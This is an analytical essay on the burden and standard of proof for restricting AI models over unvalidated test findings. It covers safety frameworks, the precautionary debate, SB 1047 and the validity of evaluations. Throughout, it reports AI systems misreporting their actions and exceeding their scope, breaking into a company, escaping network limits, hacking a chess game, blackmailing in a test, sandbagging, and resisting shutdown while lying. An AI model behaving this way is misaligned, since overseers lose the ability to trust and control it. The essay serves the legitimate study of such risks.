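# The burden of proof for restricting AI models on unvalidated precursor evidence

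## Precursor evidence, restrictions and the burden of proof

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before release, and increasingly during training, for abilities and tendencies that could lead to serious harm. These tests sometimes show, for example, that a model can break into well-defended computer systems or that it misreports its actions to users. The developer, or a government with authority over the developer, must then decide whether to restrict the model, although no harm has occurred and they don't know whether it would without a restriction.

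Developers now face this choice regularly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe arguments at both companies over whether to release their newest models, keep them for internal use or stop training new ones. Her sources disagreed about whether researchers can solve the underlying control problem.

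### Two kinds of precursor

A precursor is a behaviour or capability that testers see in a model and take as an early sign of a serious harm. The term comes from a narrower one, "precursory capability", which *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) adapted from nuclear safety, where engineers map the chains of events that can end in an accident. The paper defines a precursory capability as a "but for" skill, one without which some more dangerous ability is impossible. In its example, a thief cannot burgle a vault without locksmithing skills, and cannot pick locks without good hand-eye coordination. Similarly, a model cannot reason about undermining its overseers until it can reason that others are able to affect it.

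Even when a harm can't happen without a certain skill, the presence of that skill may be very weak evidence that the harm will happen. Most people with good hand-eye coordination, for example, never rob a bank. Pistillo and Stix wanted developers to share information early, and a necessary step is enough to justify that. Someone who restricts a model because of a precursor is making a stronger claim, that models with the trait are more likely to cause the harm than models without it.

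Precursors are either capabilities, meaning what a model can do, or propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) draws this distinction for safety testing in general. Helping with weapons or hacking is a capability, while deceiving testers and exceeding authorised scope are propensities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends measuring both, because a capability shows what hazard exists and a propensity bears on how likely the model is to bring it about. A malicious user can exploit a capability even in a well-behaved model, but a bad tendency matters only as far as the model has the skill and access to act on it.

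OpenAI's model Astra is a current example of a capability finding. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can independently find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating. The company had not classified the model as Critical, but it paused all Astra work that did not meet tightened security rules.

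OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its propensities. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* describes two regressions in internal tests. The model was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", so some of the behavior that worried the testers was close to what would have made the product useful.

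### What validation would take

A precursor is unvalidated until someone shows, by comparison with actual outcomes, that it predicts the harm. To make that comparison, researchers would take a large number of models, record which ones show the precursor, deploy them all, and count how many in each group went on to cause the harm. They could also count how often a decision-maker relying on the precursor would restrict a model that would not have caused the harm (a false alarm) or fail to restrict one that goes on to cause it (a missed harm).

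Nobody can run this study for the harms that worry people most, partly because a small sample can easily miss a rare catastrophe. Suppose that one in every hundred models with some trait would cause a catastrophe. A sample of 13 such models would contain no catastrophe about 88% of the time, which is also what we would see if the trait had no connection to catastrophe. Restriction removes further evidence, because nobody sees what a restricted model would have done without the restriction. False alarms therefore mostly go undetected, while missed harms come to light. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that irreversible or global harms would remove that feedback.

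In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied situations in which an AI system escapes effective human control and people cannot easily regain it. They scored 13 leading models on 29 tasks covering misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three results, reasoning that danger requires all three at once. Because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, they compared the scores with behaviour in 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the risky objective and evaded a monitor. The correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84 across models, but it fell to 0.57 at the level of individual scenarios.

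That is decent evidence that tests needing few resources predict the results of tests needing many, but much weaker evidence about how models behave in the real world. The team built each scenario out of the same traits that the score measures, and in at least one scenario the system prompt includes an instruction to hide a copy of malicious code. Real incidents would offer a more independent check. More generally, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that test results are difficult to map to actual harms, especially for the most advanced systems.

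Tests also miss flaws, so none of this favours leaving models alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model might do. Its predecessor, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release.

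### The range of restrictions

A restriction is any limit on a model's training, release or use. A duty to report is among the lightest. Pistillo and Stix propose that developers tell a government AI safety institute about a precursory capability as soon as they identify it and before deployment. This would place little burden on developers and none on their customers.

The next restriction is to release a model with added safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models with extra security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, 2025). The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026 adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help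 Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

Under staged access, a model reaches more people only as evidence accumulates. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now separates sandboxed research, use by its own employees and outside release, with a safety review before each step. A delayed release stops the model at the last of these reviews. While a delay lasts, it can be hard to tell from a cancellation. Mint's report describes OpenAI as "scrapping" the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) describes the company as postponing it.

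Withdrawal takes a model away from people who already use it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model in July 2026 after the model posted its benchmark results publicly despite an instruction to keep them private. Governments can also restrict a model, as the United States did in June 2026 with its order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

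Halting training is the most severe restriction because it stops the next model as well as the present one. In August 2026, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Neither halt was based on a precursor alone, so they are poor evidence that a developer would stop training over a test result by itself. Before the August halt, OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, and there was also the preliminary finding about Astra. The September halt followed a model's escape from its network restrictions during training.

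This order ranks the restrictions roughly by how burdensome they are, not by how much they protect. To protect, a restriction has to apply where the harm would start. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The public never had access to the models that broke into Hugging Face, so delaying their release would not have prevented the break-in.

### Three questions behind the burden of proof

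People who say that "the burden of proof should lie with the developer" may mean that the developer must produce the evidence, that the developer loses if the evidence is inconclusive, or that the evidence of safety must be very strong. In law, the burden of proof covers the first two: who must supply the evidence and who loses if it falls short. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden, such as "more likely than not" in most civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones.

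The law can require one party to supply evidence but make the other lose if the evidence is insufficient. For example, it could force a developer to hand over every test result and still allow the release unless the government proved danger. The distinction matters because the usual argument for placing the burden on developers is about information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry, who wrote in his *Nuclear Tests* dissent that the party creating a threat may hold most of the knowledge about it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds the same reasoning in several proposals, which hold that providers should bear the risk of demonstrating compliance because they know more than regulators.

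Developers' superior knowledge of their models is a good reason to make them test and disclose. It is less clearly a reason to decide against them when they have tested honestly and the question is still open, since they then have nothing left to reveal. Defenders of the proposals can reply that developers have an incentive to test badly if every unclear case is decided in their favor. This reply is persuasive when nobody can check the quality of the testing, but less so when outside experts can repeat it.

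Suppose a model completes some simulated attacks on a defended network and fails at others, and everyone agrees that, given these results, there is a 20% probability that it would cause serious harm.

| Who must prove what | Standard of proof | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Government must prove danger | More likely than not | Leave alone |
| Government must prove danger | At least a 10% chance | Restrict |
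| Developer must prove safety | More likely than not | Leave alone |
| Developer must prove safety | At least 95% certain | Restrict |

If the standard of proof is "more likely than not", moving the burden from the government to the developer doesn't change the decision, because the evidence puts the probability of safety at 80%. Changing the standard reverses the decision whoever bears the burden. Much of the argument about who should prove what may therefore be about how much proof is enough. The rival positions in this field each cover both questions at once. A precautionary standard lets a credible but unproven threat of grave harm justify restriction, while an evidence-first standard requires strong evidence before costly restrictions.

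When there is no evidence to weigh, the burden of proof decides the case by itself. If the developer never ran the test, the side with the burden loses, so the model is released if the government had to prove danger and withheld if the developer had to prove safety.

Actual findings seldom come with an agreed probability. OpenAI's position on Astra in August was "We cannot rule it out", which is not a probability. That is enough to justify a restriction if the developer must show safety, but it gives almost no support to a government that must show danger. OpenAI has adopted the stricter rule, under which doubt counts against the activity, on a small scale inside its own laboratories. Staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The pause does little enough harm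 that the rule is easy to accept.

### How company safety frameworks turn results into restrictions

Developers set out their answers in frontier AI safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025. The basic if-then rule in these frameworks is that if a measured indicator of risk reaches a set threshold, protection must reach a matching level. Under the benchmark that Stelling and colleagues use, a developer that cannot achieve that protection should pause development or deployment.

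Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. On that basis, it tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. None of the five criteria requires proof that the measured capability predicts the harm. Testers compare each model with two thresholds. "High" means that the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. "Critical" means that the model could open new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a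 board committee oversees the decision.

The framework suits capabilities better than propensities. In the 2025 version, deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards were only "research categories", for which OpenAI was still working out threat models and evaluations. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as explaining that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". By then OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It has since introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Aviation regulators also require safety cases from manufacturers, and *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the practice as placing the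 burden of proof on the developer. In aviation, however, the regulator sets the maximum risk, whereas a company that writes its own framework sets that limit itself.

Most frameworks leave the limit vague. Bengio and colleagues found that many do not explicitly connect capabilities to real-world impact, so a company's tolerance for risk shows only in what it does. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from established high-risk industries. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. But if a document specifies no standard of proof, an outsider cannot tell whether a restriction followed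 from the rule or from the judgement of whoever was in charge.

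## Whether to act on warnings or wait for evidence

Company frameworks rarely specify how much proof a restriction needs, so governments, academics and investors have argued about this elsewhere, mostly in disputes over legislation. The International AI Safety Report calls the problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave them unprepared or without time to act.

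### The precautionary principle

A defender of the precautionary standard can argue as follows:

1. Some harms from AI would be too large or too permanent to correct afterwards.
2. Conclusive evidence that a model will cause such a harm may not exist until the harm has happened.
3. Restricting a model usually costs much less than the harm would, and whoever imposed the restriction can lift it if the warning proves wrong.
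4. Therefore a credible warning of grave harm can justify a restriction before anyone has shown the warning to be reliable.

Environmental lawyers call this reasoning the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' Earth Summit in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote a stronger version, the Wingspread Statement. It calls for precautionary measures when any activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent rather than the public.

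The Rio version is weaker than it looks, because it rules out only one excuse for doing nothing and doesn't shift the burden of proof. A government following it would still have to argue that a model poses a serious threat and that restricting the model would do more good than harm, which is hard without some idea of how much harm the restriction would prevent. Under the Wingspread version, the developer loses whenever the evidence is inconclusive. People who invoke "the precautionary principle" for AI without specifying a version could mean either.

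The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because precautions also create threats of harm. For example, withdrawing a model that security teams use to find flaws in their own software may leave those flaws for attackers to find. The Wingspread rule avoids this contradiction only if restricting a model doesn't count as an activity. That's easier to accept when a developer hasn't released the model than when a government takes it away from people who depend on it.

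### The ruin argument

Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors defend a narrower form of the strong precautionary principle in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), a paper mainly about genetically modified crops. They apply it only to "ruin", meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for smaller risks, because a society can recover from a limited loss and learn from it.

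Small risks of ruin add up when they are repeated, because nobody recovers from ruin. Suppose each new model carries an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. The chance of surviving *n* models is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after 100 models and less than 1% after 500. A society that keeps taking this risk will almost certainly be destroyed eventually, however much each model benefits people. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that anyone who proposes an activity that risks ruin must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

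The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that each model carries the same risk. If developers learned enough from each model to halve the risk of the next, the total risk over an endless series would be only about 2%. The argument is therefore strongest when developers don't learn from earlier models, which is a fair worry for harms that would leave nobody alive to study them.

The argument that any chance of ruin justifies restricting a model gives less support to restrictions based on precursors than it first seems to. No test can show that the chance is zero, so a developer following this argument must restrict every model, whether or not it shows the precursor. To restrict some models and release others, a decision-maker has to know that the precursor raises the probability of ruin, and nobody has validated that link.

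Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* similarly objects that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable once human extinction enters the calculation, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. It recommends the Manhattan Project as an example. In 1942, physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the atmosphere would dissipate it, and found that they could not. The first nuclear test went ahead three years later. This is an odd example for those who want evidence of danger before restricting AI, because the physicists obtained evidence of safety before the test. They also had a theory good enough to settle the question, which AI researchers lack.

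### Requiring developers to prove safety

Some advocates of precaution would make developers prove beyond reasonable doubt that their models are safe. Critics reply that nobody knows what such a proof would look like, so the rule, taken literally, would ban AI development. Demanding proof makes sense when regulators already know that some designs are safe and want companies to use them. Without that knowledge, officials might settle for thousands of pages of paperwork that only the largest companies can afford to produce, or for proof of something narrow, such as that a model never prints a racial slur, which has little to do with catastrophe. Testing alone can't prove a model safe, because ruling out a rare disaster would take far more tests without a failure than any developer could run.

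The objection works well against a standard of "beyond reasonable doubt", but less well against placing the burden of proof on developers. A government could instead require a safety case, as aviation regulators do, and set the maximum risk itself. If no developer could yet make such a case for its most capable models, the rule would in effect ban those models until one could. Some supporters of the rule would welcome that, but they should then defend it as a ban and address the drawbacks of banning those models.

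### The evidence-first argument and SB 1047

The opposing argument starts from the costs of restriction:

1. Restricting a model imposes definite costs on its developer, its users and the people it would have helped.
2. A government that imposes such costs owes those people a justification that they could reasonably accept.
3. An unvalidated precursor doesn't supply one, because nobody can say how much harm the restriction would prevent.
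4. Therefore governments should study the risk and leave costly restrictions until the evidence is strong.

In 2024 this argument helped defeat a California bill, SB 1047. According to the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would have required developers of frontier models to adopt safety protocols before training, build in the ability to shut a model down, and assess its risks before release. It would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

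Representative Zoe Lofgren opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in a letter to state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models but ample evidence of harms such as discrimination. She also objected that the bill based liability on guidance that did not exist, since nobody had yet developed standardised tests of whether a model could cause a "critical harm". She told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill had "very little public safety benefit" (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). Wiener disputed several of her claims in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) and described innovation and public safety as complementary.

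Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but he accepted a good deal of the precautionary argument. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and called for "proactive guardrails". His main complaint was that the bill selected models by the cost and computing power of their training, so it would have applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model while missing smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He also insisted that any Californian approach be based on "empirical evidence and science".

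Newsom objected more to the bill's trigger than to acting early. A rule based on measured capabilities would address his objection better than one based on size, but he did not say whether an unvalidated test result would count as empirical evidence. Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that it was "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that existing law already covers every computer system, so governments should add new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk. He pointed out that earlier fears, such as those about OpenAI's GPT-2, had mostly not come true, and that poorly designed rules, such as mandatory back doors in encryption, can weaken security.

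Marginal risk usually means the risk that a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. Casado defines it more narrowly, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. The difference matters a lot in cybersecurity, where a model that made a familiar kind of attack ten times cheaper would add a great deal of risk in the usual sense but might add none in Casado's. He acknowledges that he has a financial interest in the outcome. He told Fortune (2024) that a venture capitalist should have a voice in the debate but shouldn't drive it, and that he had been driving it.

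### Estimates that nobody can check

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed argument that governments lack a good enough justification for acting on warnings about AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster could defend an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and calculating the effects of a big one. Nobody has an equivalent model of technological progress and how governments will respond to it.

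That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median among expert forecasters was 0.38%.

Track records also can't show whom to trust about tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is identical except that she never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better, so a person could exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without being detected.

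*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay republished under that title in 2026, concludes that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that would help even if existential risk were negligible. It argues that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of evidence falls on those who want the limits. The 2026 version adds that estimates of existential risk had become no more rigorous.

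One reader of the original essay asked whether the uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low, or that restrictions would increase it, as Narayanan and Kapoor also believe. One could equally demand policies that would help even if the risk were high. Their case for leaving AI development alone therefore depends more on their view of legitimate government than on their view of forecasting. That view of government gives a state a serious reason to hesitate before issuing an order, but it has little bearing on a company that postpones its own model, and they accept that forecasts may be useful to private decision-makers. Their argument is also weaker for harms such as hacking, because there are many past attacks to learn from.

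Based on AI incidents so far, a Breakthrough Journal essay finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. It notes that every high-profile incident involved models in training or under test. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards it uses in its products and given the agents impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment. The essay compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft until something fails. It accepts that AI brings real risks, mainly from people who misuse it.

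The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a tendency seen under extreme conditions will appear in normal use. But a prototype that crashes into a town still causes harm, and the Hugging Face agents broke into a real company. The clean record of released models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it would be the same whether their safeguards worked or were unnecessary.

### Whether the evidence is biased

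Five days before Newsom's veto, seventeen researchers proposed a middle course in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard", because major legislation might do more harm than good if lawmakers did not clearly understand the risk. They still wanted governments to act, and called for more transparency, tests that would give early warning of dangerous capabilities, and reporting of harms after release.

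The terms "highly committal" and "high" are left undefined. A duty to publish test results is presumably not highly committal and an order to withdraw a model presumably is, but it's hard to say whether a two-month delay would be.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Researchers tend to study whatever is easy to measure, and many receive money from the companies that regulation would affect. There is also no record of harms that have not yet happened. Nine successful missions made engineers more willing to neglect safety warnings about the space shuttle Challenger, which was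 destroyed on its tenth launch.

These are good reasons not to treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. They don't show that any particular warning is right, and some biases inflate estimates of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that giving a high probability of doom can signal commitment to the safety community.

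Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer argued that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print both statements beside a passage from a letter about SB 1047 by Lofgren and her colleagues, and invite readers to guess which is which.

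Casper and colleagues describe a pattern in which an industry promotes doubt about a harm and then cites that doubt as a reason to wait. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway found the same pattern in the debates over acid rain and the ozone layer. S. J. Green, who had helped run such a campaign as head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose.

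This history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but honest and dishonest people can make the same request. Whether the request is reasonable depends on what evidence already exists. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so demanding more proof was unreasonable. Nobody has comparable evidence linking a precursor in an AI model to a catastrophe.

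The tobacco case is therefore a poor precedent for restricting a product before anyone has shown that it does harm, but a much better one for compulsory disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws this lesson from the suppression of independent research on tobacco and from energy companies' internal documents about the risks of climate change.

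### Rules that produce evidence

The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' argument is their distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing evidence. A mistaken process rule also does much less harm, since a company wrongly covered by a registration requirement just fills in some unnecessary forms.

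"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 process rules that governments could adopt immediately, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. By its count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States only one.

Unless developers are required to look for danger, they may have good reason not to. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down hazards, because an opposing lawyer could later show the documents to a jury. A company that follows this advice is safer in court but knows less about its own product. A government that waits for evidence without requiring anyone to collect it could wait a very long time.

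Some developers will object that disclosure leads to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

The line between procedural and substantive rules is not always clear. A requirement to complete independent tests before release governs how a developer works, but it also delays the release until the tests are finished. If the testers can withhold approval until they are satisfied, the requirement can become a ban. It therefore makes more sense to base the standard of proof on how a rule affects the model's availability than on whether the rule is called procedural or substantive.

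The seventeen researchers have since accepted much of this argument. By July 2025, writing with three new co-authors, they acknowledged that people had sometimes used evidence-based policy as an excuse for inaction, and gave tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. They still wanted credible evidence and a focus on marginal risk, and did not endorse restricting models on unvalidated findings.

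The California report, which Newsom requested in the month of his veto, goes further by widening what counts as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues include simulations, adversarial tests, historical comparisons and scientific reasoning as well as observed harms, so a precursor counts as evidence before any harm has occurred. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. Prediction is harder for AI, because physicists can predict an explosion from a well-tested theory, while no such theory connects a model's test results to a catastrophe. The wider definition therefore does not make precursor findings strong evidence.

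The report also records how quickly such findings accumulated after the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. These are the developers' own measurements of what their models can do, so they are harder to dismiss as speculation by outsiders, but they don't show how often anyone has used the models to cause serious harm.

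### Where the disagreement remains

Both sides now support requiring developers to test models, disclose the results and report incidents. Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, focused on these requirements, and his office quoted the California report's passage on the growing evidence of risk to support it. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not include SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

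The remaining dispute is about whether to withdraw a model, delay it for a long time or halt its training when nobody has validated the link between the precursor and the harm. Casper and colleagues offer little support for such restrictions, since they accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. Justifying such restrictions requires either the ruin argument, which doesn't easily distinguish one model from another, or some estimate of how much the precursor raises the probability of harm.

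People who want to wait should be able to say what evidence, short of the harm itself, would change their minds. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would match particular capabilities and harms to policy responses in advance, so that people who disagree about the probability of a danger could still agree on what to do if signs of it appeared. Casper and colleagues call the milestones towards this blueprint "unworkably vague", because it is unclear what would count as reaching them.

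## Judging whether a precursor predicts harm

Before using a test result to estimate how much a precursor raises the probability of harm, a decision-maker can ask four questions:

1. Does the test measure what its name suggests? Psychologists call this construct validity.
2. Does the behaviour also appear outside the test? This is external validity.
3. Do models with the precursor go on to cause the harm more often than models without it? This is predictive validity.
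4. Does the model add to what people can already do with existing tools? This is the question of marginal risk.

The order of the questions matters because a "no" to one usually leaves little reason to expect a "yes" to the later ones. A badly named test could still happen to predict harm, but someone would have to show that it does.

### What the test measures

Researchers score a model on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, by how many it refuses. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether that score reflects a single tendency to refuse. They used the results of 81 models on 398 requests from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. They hid a fifth of the results at a time and tried to predict them from the rest. If one tendency explained which requests a model refused, a formula with a single trait should have predicted the hidden results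 about as well as a formula with several. The best single-trait formula had a prediction error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a formula with separate traits for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

The copyright requests, about a quarter of the total, differ most from the rest. Whether a model recites a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, as Stewart and colleagues point out. Suppose one model complies with all 100 copyright requests and refuses everything else. Another helps with all 56 requests about chemical and biological harm and 44 about cybercrime, but refuses the rest, including the copyright requests. Both models refuse about 75% of the requests, so a trigger that restricted any model that refused fewer than 80% would restrict both.

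The audit covers one benchmark at one date, and two language models judged the answers. The team accepts that a blended score can still rank models by overall safety. But a decision-maker worried about biological weapons should use the results for those requests instead of the blended score. The blended score can also mislead someone comparing developers. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability to refuse behaved differently on 13 requests. When the team matched the models separately for each type of request, they behaved differently on only one.

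Construct validity is harder to establish for propensities, because names such as "deception" already imply a motive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, criticises research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe caused great excitement by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs.

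Summerfield and colleagues argue that much of the research on AI scheming relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and overstates its results. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. Models that were simply following instructions would do the same. Another team reported that models hacked a game of chess, but its definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the main result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of its games.

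Their most useful suggestion is to repeat an experiment with a harmless story. Several studies give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to let itself be shut down, and report that it sometimes resists the shutdown. A researcher could instead tell the model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If it wavered as often, the original result would be evidence of how the model handles conflicting instructions, and very little evidence of self-preservation. This check takes little work, and a government could reasonably ask for it before restricting a model over such a finding.

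The sharpest dispute was over an Anthropic experiment in which models playing a company's assistant discovered an employee's affair and sometimes used it for blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues objected that the scenario put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, agreed that the team had closed off alternatives until the harmful option was the best one left. But he denied that the team had told the model to choose that option, since the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger added that they had been very open that this was a stress test, and that researchers were not necessarily to blame if others misread the results. Some researchers also objected to people treating a critique of particular studies as a verdict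 on the whole field.

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, has answered the objection that models in these experiments are only playing a part. *OpenAI's o1 tried to avoid being shut down and lied about it* reports Apollo's point that a model playing an evil AI could still do real damage once people were using it.

These replies are good reasons to take the behaviour seriously, but they don't show how often it would occur outside staged tests. If a model is role-playing, its behaviour in use will depend on how often real situations resemble the test scenario. Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, thinks the critics' core recommendations are hard to dispute and suspects people mainly disagree about how widely the criticisms apply. Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they think the risk of scheming deserves to be taken seriously,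 and they don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

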